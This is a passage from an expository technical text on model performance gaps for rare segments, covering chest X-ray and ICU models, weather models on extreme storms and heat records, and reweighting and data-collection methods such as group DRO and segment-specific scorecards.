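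Ordinary training left large gaps. For enlarged hearts, the share of cases the models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Two kinds of correction closed the gap on new Boston patients with almost no loss of AUC. One trains the model to do better on whichever group it currently handles worst. The other, which includes the DANN method described earlier, removes information about the patient's group from the model's internal features.

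Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Overall AUC carried over well, as accuracy on the line would predict, but equality between groups often did not. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was highest, at 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs. It was −0.50 for gaps between groups defined by both race and sex in detecting collapsed lungs.

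A gap between groups can appear at a new hospital even if the model had none before. One model, trained in the ordinary way on Stanford's X-rays, under-diagnosed men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left it 3.2 points higher for women.

A developer who has data only from the first hospital can still choose a model that is likely to have smaller gaps elsewhere. On average, models whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group had smaller gaps at other hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the first. But even at the first hospital, models with more equal under-diagnosis across age groups for "no finding" had less equal calibration, so their stated probabilities were more reliable for some age groups than for others. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers,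 told Trafton of MIT News that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients, and train their own models if they have enough data.

### Mortality models and rare emergencies

Patients can also be under-represented because of their condition. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care readings to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Only 13% of the patients in the main dataset died, and an ordinary test set contains few examples of any particular emergency. The researchers therefore created test cases by taking records of real patients who had healthy readings and survived, and changing one or more readings to dangerous values.

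In these tests, the models missed 66% of the injuries. When only one vital sign was abnormal, logistic regression and a small neural network each flagged about 38% of the cases, and a larger network flagged 22%. The larger network's predictions could also be erratic. It gave one patient with a moderate brain injury a 1% risk of death, but gave a 58% risk to another who differed only in having a better movement score. Logistic regression's predictions for brain injuries were more reasonable, with a risk of at least 30% for every severe case.

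The 66% comes from invented patients, so it doesn't estimate the share of real patients whom such models would miss. Many of the invented patients had dangerous readings on one measure and healthy readings on all the others, a combination that may rarely occur. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the rest were labelled "death" or "survival" using published ranges for healthy and critical readings. Some people with critical readings survive, so a low predicted risk is not always a mistake. The test does show that these models had not learned some basic medical relationships. For example, several hardly changed their risk estimate as a patient's breathing slowed to a dangerous rate.

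### Three causes behind a raw gap

A raw performance gap can come from too few training examples, from poor recordings or labels, or from cases that are harder for anyone. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a shortage of examples adds variance and inherently hard cases add noise. Wrong labels can distort both what the model learns and its measured score.

| Gap | Too few examples | Poor data or labels | Harder for anyone |
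|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women's faces | Likely, but nobody outside the companies has seen the training data | Image quality is not the main cause, given the South African results | Unknown, because the people who labelled the portraits also used names and titles |
| Black speakers' recordings | Likely | Perhaps a small part | Unlikely to be the words, which were easier to predict |
| Women's chest X-rays | Unlikely, since women supplied nearly half the images | Likely, if the reports repeat doctors' omissions | Unknown |
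| Subtle hip fractures | Possible, at 6% of fractures | No sign of it | Likely |
| Degenerative joint disease | No, since it was the largest of the labelled subtypes | Likely | Likely |

The best evidence that a shortage of examples contributes to a performance gap comes from speech recognition, where researchers have changed the training data and measured the result. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a recogniser fine-tuned on recordings selected by a dialect classifier. Its word error rate on African American English fell by a relative 7.7%, and the disparity with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. Audio quality may account for a little of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues measured, since human transcribers marked passages as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers'.

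For X-rays, an experiment could separate the causes more clearly. Several radiologists would read the same images without seeing the original reports, and a later scan or test would settle the diagnosis. If the radiologists also missed more disease in women than in men, the women's images would be harder for anyone to read. If they did not, and the gap shrank after the model was retrained on the corrected labels, the original labels would be the cause.

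### Whether the gaps have narrowed

The size of a performance gap between groups depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose the word error rate falls from 40% to 10% for one group and from 20% to 5% for another. The gap has narrowed from 20 points to 5, but the first group still has twice the error rate of the second.

Among the five speech systems of 2020, Apple's was the least accurate, with error rates of 45% for Black speakers and 23% for white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with 27% and 15%. The gap was 22 points for Apple and 12 for Microsoft, but the ratio barely differed, at 2.0 and 1.8. If later systems improved in the same way, error rates would have fallen by more points for Black speakers than for white speakers, but the ratio between them would have changed little.

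A ratio of average error rates can understate the difference between groups. Koenecke and colleagues considered a transcript useless if its word error rate was above 50%. By that standard, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers, a ratio of about 14.

Only a repeat of the same test on newer systems can show a trend, and the face-analysis retest is the clearest example. The gap narrowed by many percentage points at the three companies named in the first test. The later speech figures do not show a trend, because Scott and colleagues used single words read from a list, an easier test than the conversation Koenecke and colleagues had used. The chest X-ray studies of 2021, 2024 and 2025 cannot show progress either, because they compared different age groups and used different models.

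## How weather models handle events rarer than their training data

Researchers can test how a shortage of examples affects a weather model by deleting every strong storm from the training data and training the model again. If the new model fails on strong storms, a conditional shift is an unlikely explanation, because the laws of physics are the same in every ocean. Researchers can also compare the model's forecasts with conventional ones, which computers calculate from the equations of physics. In medicine, when a model does worse on a group of patients, researchers can seldom tell how much of the loss comes from a shortage of examples.

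A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid and predicts their values six or twelve hours later. To forecast several days ahead, it repeats this step with its own prediction as the new input. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

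### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this experiment with a model called FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, and made five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015:

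- The full set contained everything.
- The second set left out every global snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale.
- The third set was as small as the second, but the researchers removed snapshots at random and kept all the strong cyclones.
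- The last two sets left out strong cyclones in one ocean only, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. For one of these storms, Hurricane Lee, almost all forecasts from networks trained on the full and randomly reduced sets had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

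The results for the 20 storms together were similar. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the second training set, the networks trained on that set predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. The networks trained on the randomly reduced set did about as well as those trained on everything, so a general shortage of data cannot be the reason.

Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. But a forecaster who relied on them would have expected a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 storm was coming.

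The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better on storms in that ocean. They predicted that every storm tested there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they did about as well as the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. They were still less accurate overall, perhaps because their training data contained fewer strong storms.

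### Extrapolation and transfer between regions

A model could forecast a storm of unprecedented strength by extrapolating from weaker storms, or by transferring what it learned from equally strong storms in another region. FourCastNet showed some transfer but no substantial extrapolation.

Transfer worked only between storms of the same kind. All the training sets still included many storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. The two kinds of storm have different energy sources and wind patterns. Transfer required the whole pattern of wind, pressure and heat to be similar, not just the pressure.

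*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined a case that appeared to require extrapolation. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the event well.

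Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, up to 126 mm. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, the researchers edited the training data so that similar storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 mm in 12 hours. They left Dubai's records unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the edited data. If GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms, its rainfall forecast should have stayed the same. The forecast fell to just over 30 mm, although GraphCast still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressures and was about as accurate as before on global weather.

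This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the edit limited the storms' recorded rainfall instead of removing the storms. GraphCast therefore learned, wrongly, that even the strongest storms of this kind bring only 30 mm.

GraphCast also had trouble with events that were rare but not unprecedented. The researchers chose five of the heaviest such rainstorms from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included heavier storms.

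Such underestimates also have causes other than rarity. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, although the storm was equally rare in both cases. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to smoothing, in which a model predicts moderate rain over a wide area instead of heavy rain in one place. If a model predicts heavy rain 100 km from where it falls, the usual training score penalises it twice, once for the rain that did not fall and once for the rain it missed. Smoothing can therefore improve the model's score, especially several days ahead, when the location is uncertain.

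### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on a much larger set of events, the temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke local records from the training period. On land, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points, so these records are not independent events.

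The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The machine-learning models were mostly more accurate over all cases, but the physics-based forecast was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) call the study the most comprehensive test of its kind.

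The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record. A model that rarely forecasts values outside the range of its training data would produce this pattern. For example, if the old record is 40°C and the model never predicts more than that, its forecast is at least 1°C too low on a 41°C day and at least 4°C too low on a 44°C day.

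Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. The three learned models each give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based forecast simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 42°C, and a day has an 80% chance of a high of 40°C and a 20% chance of a high of 45°C. The average is 41°C, so a model that predicts averages never forecasts a record on such days. A physics-based simulation forecasts one about a fifth of the time, which is the correct frequency.

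This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but probably not why their errors were larger. On days that reach 45°C, a forecast of the average is 4 degrees too low. A simulation that picked one of the two outcomes at random would be 5 degrees too low four times out of five and otherwise exactly right, so its average error would also be 4 degrees. The physics-based forecast must have had some other advantage, perhaps its finer grid or the fact that its equations still hold at unprecedented temperatures.

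Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned models from Google, GenCast and FGN, on heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
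|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39% to 45% | (baseline) |
| ECMWF after statistical correction | 9% to 16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11% to 21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9% to 17% | 24% |

Both learned models clearly beat the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. But a simple statistical correction, of a kind weather services routinely apply, removed most of that ensemble's complete misses. The learned models' remaining advantage is that they assign probabilities better.

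The result also depends on which temperature dataset is used as the reference. ECMWF's operational estimates contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The table uses the operational estimates. With ERA5 as the reference, the learned models no longer had a consistent advantage. With measurements from 5,778 weather stations as the reference, their Brier scores for records were again better than the physics-based ensemble's, by 7% to 19%. The study covers only temperature in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits on extrapolation.

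### A benchmark of 178 cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and scored it by the probability density at the storm's true position.

| Storms | Learned model | Share of storms placed better than by ECMWF's ensemble |
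|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 106 from 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% |
| 41 from 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% |
| 41 from 2025 | FGN | about 90% |

For FGN, the 95% interval is about 77% to 96%, so the small number of storms does not put its lead in doubt. The researchers scored a storm only if at least ten forecasts from every ensemble contained it at five or more time steps, which excluded 12 of the 53 storms from 2025. Excluding them probably did not favour FGN, because across all 53 storms, 79% of its forecasts contained the storm, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble. However, every test began with a real cyclone, so the scores do not count false alarms.

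FGN was less successful at predicting the storms' strength. For roughly the first half of the 15-day forecasts, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the reference. FGN's storms still had a realistic structure. The learned models reproduced the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

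Models trained on ERA5 probably underestimate cyclone winds in large part because of the training data. ERA5's grid points are about 28 km apart, which is too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds, so even a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will underestimate them. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a related Google model on the same kind of coarse data plus records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their true peak winds. In three-day forecasts, its average error in peak wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised high-resolution physics-based model. Underestimated winds are therefore not always a sign that a model cannot handle rare storms.

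### Why the results are compatible

The studies tested different models on different quantities, and the events were not equally rare, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about whether learned models can forecast extremes.

| Study | Learned models | Quantity | Rarity of the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | FourCastNet | Cyclone pressure | Stronger than any tropical cyclone in training | Failure |
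| Sun and colleagues | GraphCast, AIFS | Rainfall in Dubai | Unprecedented there, but not elsewhere | Success |
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | Heat, cold and wind | Local records | Physics-based forecast better |
| Wessel and colleagues | GenCast, FGN | Heat | Local records | Learned models better on most references |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | GenCast, FGN | Cyclone position | Hurricane strength, with many precedents | Learned models better |
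| Chalumeau and colleagues | GenCast, FGN | Peak wind | Hurricane strength, with many precedents | Physics-based ensemble closer |

A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. A model can therefore predict an unprecedented storm's path but be wrong about its strength, as FourCastNet was. Unusual paths are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

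Local records are also an easier test than the withheld cyclones. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Seville, so a global model could predict the London record just by applying what it learned from similar heat elsewhere.

A model can make useful forecasts of extremes a few days ahead and still misjudge how often they occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate model, then compared it with 50,000 runs of the climate model. The network misjudged the frequency of week-long heatwaves, even those expected about once a decade. But its forecasts were good enough to identify which of 400 climate-model runs were heading towards a heatwave. The researchers duplicated those runs and stopped others, which let them accurately estimate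 the frequency of heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years.

The successes of GenCast and FGN do not show that they can extrapolate, because their training data contained many hurricanes and probably heat comparable to the local records. A direct test would be to retrain one of them without strong cyclones, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, and see whether any forecast in its ensemble includes a Category 5 storm.

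## Does more training data from a segment close its gap?

A developer who finds a weak segment usually plans to collect more examples from it. The cyclone experiment supports this plan, because FourCastNet failed on the strongest tropical storms when the researchers removed them from its training data, but not when they removed the same amount of data at random. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser on recordings of African American English also reduced its errors on that dialect. A developer who cannot get more examples can give the existing ones more weight, so that a rare segment counts for more in the average loss.

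In other experiments, however, extra examples from a weak segment made no difference or lowered accuracy. A segment's own examples help more than others only if the model can learn something from them that it can't learn from the rest of the data.

### A scaling formula for segments

A formula published in 2021 separates the effect of data from the segment from the effect of data in general. If the training set has n cases, of which n_g come from segment g, then

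error on g ≈ a × n_g^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + c

The first term shrinks only when the training data gains cases from the segment itself, while the second shrinks with added cases from any segment. The constant c is the error that no amount of data removes. Each segment has its own values of a, b, c, p and q, which researchers estimate by training models on datasets of many sizes and mixes of segments.

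Suppose segments A and B each supply 400 of 10,000 training cases, and the model is wrong on 18% of cases in each. Let p and q be ½ and c be 5% for both segments. For A, a is 2 and b is 3, so the first two terms are 10 and 3 percentage points. For B, a is 0.2 and b is 12, so the same terms are 1 and 12 percentage points.

| Training data | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 18.0% | 18.0% |
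| 1,200 more cases from the segment | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| 1,200 more cases from other segments | 17.8% | 17.3% |

The segments are equally rare and the model performs equally poorly on them, but collecting more cases from the segment itself helps A much more. Even for A, each added case helps less than the last. Halving the first term takes four times as many cases, so the next halving would take 4,800 more.

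The fitted values are unreliable in practice. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried similar formulas in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* and found that small changes in the data altered the fit substantially.

### How reweighting works

Balanced sampling draws equally from every segment during training. With 950 common cases and 50 rare ones, it draws each rare case 19 times as often as each common one. Dividing each case's loss by its segment's size has the same effect on average.

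Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets the weights by performance instead of size. It replaces the weighted sum of segment losses with the largest of them:

minimise max(R₁, R₂, …, R_K)

In the earlier toy problem, 95% of people had the value −1 and 5% had +1. Group DRO moves the best single answer from −0.9 to 0. The rare segment's loss falls from 3.61 to 1, but the common segment's rises from 0.01 to 1, and the average loss rises from 0.19 to 1.

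Training on the worst segment alone would be unstable, so the usual procedure updates the model on all segments and raises the weights of those with high losses. One version multiplies each segment's weight by e^(ηR), where R is the segment's loss and η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two segments start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, one step with η = 1 changes their weights to 31% and 69%.

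This procedure can fail if a large network memorises the rare cases. Their training loss then drops to almost zero, so the procedure stops favouring them, even though the network still fails on new cases of the same kind. Developers try to prevent this by penalising large internal values and stopping training early.

Balanced sampling by segment and group DRO both require segment labels. Just Train Twice doesn't use them to train. It trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the first model's mistakes, which stand in for the rare segment. This also gives more weight to mislabelled examples. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "cow", of which 50 show cows on beaches and 20 show other animals. The first model's predictions differ from the labels on 40 of the beach photographs and all 20 of the mislabelled ones. If the second model's training counts each of these 60 photographs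 ten times, beach photographs rise from 5% of the training weight to 27%, and mislabelled ones rise from 2% to 13%.

### Where SubpopBench found gains

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, their comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In the main test, none of the methods was given the group each case belonged to, so methods designed to balance groups balanced the labels instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. The last column shows deep feature reweighting, which trains a network normally and then retrains its final layer on balanced data. An attribute is a feature other than the label, such as a patient's sex or a photograph's background.

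| Dataset | Main difficulty | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Misleading backgrounds | 69% | 70% | 73% | 71% | 89% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Spurious correlation and rare label | 58% | 74% | 68% | 48% | 74% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Rare label and rare attributes | 42% | 74% | 75% | 60% | 76% |
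| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Rare attributes | 69% | 68% | 67% | 65% | 67% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Rare attributes | 66% | 67% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Living-17 (living things) | Attributes missing from training | 28% | 31% | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| Average of all 12 datasets | | 60% | 64% | 65% | 60% | 66% |

The results for rare attributes fit poorly with the common view, because an attribute that is rare but unrelated to the label is the clearest case of under-representation. One reason for the lack of improvement is that the methods had no group labels. Group DRO did much better when the training data included them. Another reason may be that these groups were rare in proportion but not in number. The smallest group in MIMIC-CXR had 7,846 training images, and the smallest in MultiNLI had 1,521 sentence pairs, so the first term of the scaling formula may already have been small.

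Some of the gains came with more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a developer gives the sick patients more weight in training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 875 of 900 | 740 of 900 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 82% |
| Share of positive answers that are correct | 67% | 33% |

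Yang and colleagues found this trade-off with precision on some datasets, including CheXpert. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed disease does compared with a false alarm.

Two of their other findings are useful to developers without group labels. Stopping training when accuracy on the worst-handled label peaked gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below that of the best available stopping point. Worst-group accuracy also rose consistently when the networks had first trained on larger and more varied image collections, which is evidence that general data can help weak groups too.

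### Reweighting eight examples

Many of the favourable tests had hundreds of examples from the rare groups, which a developer with a new problem may lack. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods with far fewer in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). They made eight small datasets from synthetic squares, celebrity photographs and tumour images, each with 800 training images and a strong spurious correlation. Each rare group had eight images for training and two for choosing settings. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had about 90 training images in its smallest group.

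Average worst-group accuracy across the nine datasets was 22% before correction, 36% after retraining the final layer and 48% after group DRO. Both methods used the true group labels.

Retraining the final layer often did little because the networks had already memorised the rare images. A network that already classifies all 32 images in the balanced set correctly learns almost nothing from training on them again. On the follicle dataset, where the network had not memorised the balanced set, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%. Choosing settings was also difficult because accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

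The most successful method overall, counterfactual knowledge distillation, reached 63%. It generates copies of images with the misleading feature changed, which should leave the label the same. These copies give the network new examples of the rare combinations. A teacher checks the labels, and in these tests it was another network trained on balanced data, so the method used information that the others lacked. Bender also helped to develop the method. The comparison still suggests that new examples can help where repeating the old ones does not.

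### Groups whose share makes no difference

Alloula and colleagues tested the common view more directly by varying a group's share of the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. They used coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they retrained the final layer of a partly trained model on 11 mixes of the two groups, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They fitted a straight line to that group's accuracy against its share.

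On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%. For older patients' X-rays, the slope was about zero, so a model retrained without any older patients did about as well on them as one retrained only on them. For skin photographs, including photographs from the same source in the training data mattered much more.

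The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Groups did not consistently gain more than others when they were rare in the original training data, when the original model did badly on them, or when they had unequal numbers of each label. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-rays, but retraining with more of their X-rays did not reduce the model's loss on them.

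Because the total number of training cases was fixed, every case added from one group replaced a case from the other. The slope therefore measures how much more a group's own cases help than other cases do, and more data could still help a group whose slope is zero. By this measure, older patients resemble segment B in the worked example.

The result also depends on how researchers define the groups. Dividing the skin photographs by source showed a large effect, but when they were divided by body part, the model's internal features differed about as little between groups as between random halves. Alloula and colleagues warn that a slope of zero for white and non-white patients would not show that ethnicity is irrelevant, because the non-white category combines many groups. In CelebA, giving men and women equal weight would leave blond men at about 1% of the total, because men already make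 up about 42% of the photographs and few of them are blond. Balancing all four combinations of sex and hair colour would raise blond men to 25%.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's own data matter when the model represents the groups differently. They call this the latent separation hypothesis. All the model's layers except the last convert each input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation. If sick older and sick younger patients have similar representations, a final layer that works for one group will work for the other, but if the representations differ, the final layer needs examples of both.

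They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let ε be the largest distance between the two groups' representations when both have the same label. For two final layers trained on different mixes, the bound is

change in accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

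To see why, suppose accuracy is averaged over the two labels, as in the experiments. For each label, the final layer is right when a representation falls in a certain region, and the probability of this differs by at most ε between the group and the whole population. Each model's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so between two models, the change in group accuracy is within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, accuracy on the group can change by at most 4.5 points. For the same bound to hold with plain accuracy, the groups would also need the same mix of labels.

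The bound only limits how much a group's share can matter, so it can show that the effect is small but not that there is one. It is also loose in practice. For the handwritten digits, the estimated distance was 0.17 between low and high digits and about 0.085 between red and green digits, which was close to the distance between random groups. A distance of about 0.085 allows a change of 17 points even where the true effect is nearly zero. The practical evidence for the hypothesis is therefore the correlation between separation and slope, which was significant on all three real-world datasets.

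The proof also assumes that the representation stays fixed, so it covers any classifier trained on top of that representation but not retraining the whole network, which changes the representation. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, and the effect on loss was up to ten times stronger. A group's share can therefore matter more to a developer who retrains the whole network than the gentle slopes in the main experiment suggest.

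There is still little evidence that separation causes the sensitivity. In one experiment, the researchers reduced separation by about 13% during training, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. In their more useful test, on two large pretrained X-ray models, separation was greatest for the camera view and the imaging procedure. Balancing the data by these features raised average group accuracy by two to three points. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, as expected from their lower separation.

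### When the extra data come from elsewhere

A hospital that has used all its own records has to get more data from other hospitals, whose patients and practices differ. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studies this problem with models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

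To choose between sources, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, much like the domain classifier described earlier. Hospitals that were easier to tell apart were considered less similar. The classifier's score correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was used at another, but it still helped identify useful sources. A model trained only on hospital 199's data had an AUC of 0.842 there. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

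The benefit did not extend to every group. When hospital 199 added training data from its three most similar hospitals, the worst group's accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, while a similar addition at hospital 443 raised it from 58% to 83%. These figures are very uncertain because a test set of 400 patients from hospital 199 would include only about seven Black patients and eight in the "other" category.

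Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked for a better way to choose data for a particular racial group. They started with 1,000 patients from one of the same 12 hospitals and added 1,000 from another. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the best, median and worst additions.

| Patients | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
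|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 points | +0.6 points | −4.1 points |
| White | +2.3 points | +0.7 points | −3.4 points |
| Other | +6.1 points | +1.2 points | −3.4 points |

Some of the spread is chance, since the best and worst of several noisy results will always differ. Neither a higher share of the group's patients in the training data nor a larger number of them reliably predicted a gain. Choosing sources whose patients from that group resembled those at the target hospital did not work either, although similarity between whole hospitals had been somewhat useful.

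One quantity, mean discrepancy, did track the changes in accuracy for minority groups. It is the difference between the share of patients a model predicts will die and the share who do. Part of this relation is arithmetic, because if a model predicts that 10% will die and 16% do, at least 6% of its predictions must be wrong. Measuring the discrepancy also requires training a model on the new data and testing it on labelled patients, so a hospital cannot use it to choose a source it has not yet obtained. Still, the relation suggests that adding a source with a very different death rate may do harm by shifting the model's predictions for everyone.

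### A test before paying for data

A developer can estimate the value of more segment data by taking some away. The test needs a few hundred labelled cases from the segment for testing, and as many again for training:

1. Set aside the test cases.
2. Train the model with a quarter, a half and all of the remaining segment cases. Each time, fill the empty places with cases from other segments, so that the total stays the same.
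3. Repeat each step with several random selections and average the errors on the test cases.

For segments A and B in the worked example, the scaling formula predicts these results:

| Segment cases among 10,000 | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| 400 | 18.0% | 18.0% |

With 400 test cases, A's ten-point improvement would clearly exceed chance variation, but B's one-point improvement would not. A developer should pay for more cases from A, but for B should first repeat the test after removing half of all the training data. If error rises substantially, B needs more data, and cases from any segment will help nearly as much as cases from B. If error barely changes, spending the money on better labels or new input variables is more promising.

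If a segment has too few cases for this test, you can still compare its latent separation with that of random groups of the same size. This takes little compute but gives only a rough idea of whether the segment's own cases matter.

Before buying many cases from a new source, the developer should buy a small batch, perhaps 200, and train one model with them and another with 200 of its own cases from the segment instead. It should then test both models on the same cases. If the purchased cases help much less than the developer's own, the source probably differs from the segment in some way that matters, and buying more could make the model worse.

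## The case for separate models for easy and hard segments

A developer who cannot close a segment's accuracy gap with more data can give the segment its own model. Lenders often do this with scorecards, formulas that rate loan applicants by adding or subtracting points for each fact about them. They use different scorecards for different kinds of customer. FICO's *How to Build Credit Risk Models Using AI and Machine Learning* describes the usual divisions, such as by credit product or between new and existing customers. FICO sells such models, so its account is evidence that lenders use separate scorecards, but not of how well they work.

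### When one formula cannot fit two segments

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants are employees and 20% are freelancers. In each segment, half the applicants had one payer in a year and half had several. Employees with several payers have often lost or changed jobs, and they default more than employees with one. Among freelancers, those with several payers have more clients and default less.

| | One payer | Several payers |
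|---|---|---|
| Employees' default rate | 5% | 15% |
| Freelancers' default rate | 15% | 5% |
| Prediction of the best single straight-line formula, for both | 7% | 13% |

The formula must add the same amount to every applicant with several payers. The best compromise is 6 percentage points, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This fits employees fairly well but ranks freelancers in the wrong order. Adding points for being a freelancer would not help, because both segments have an average default rate of 10%. A separate formula for each segment would fit both perfectly.

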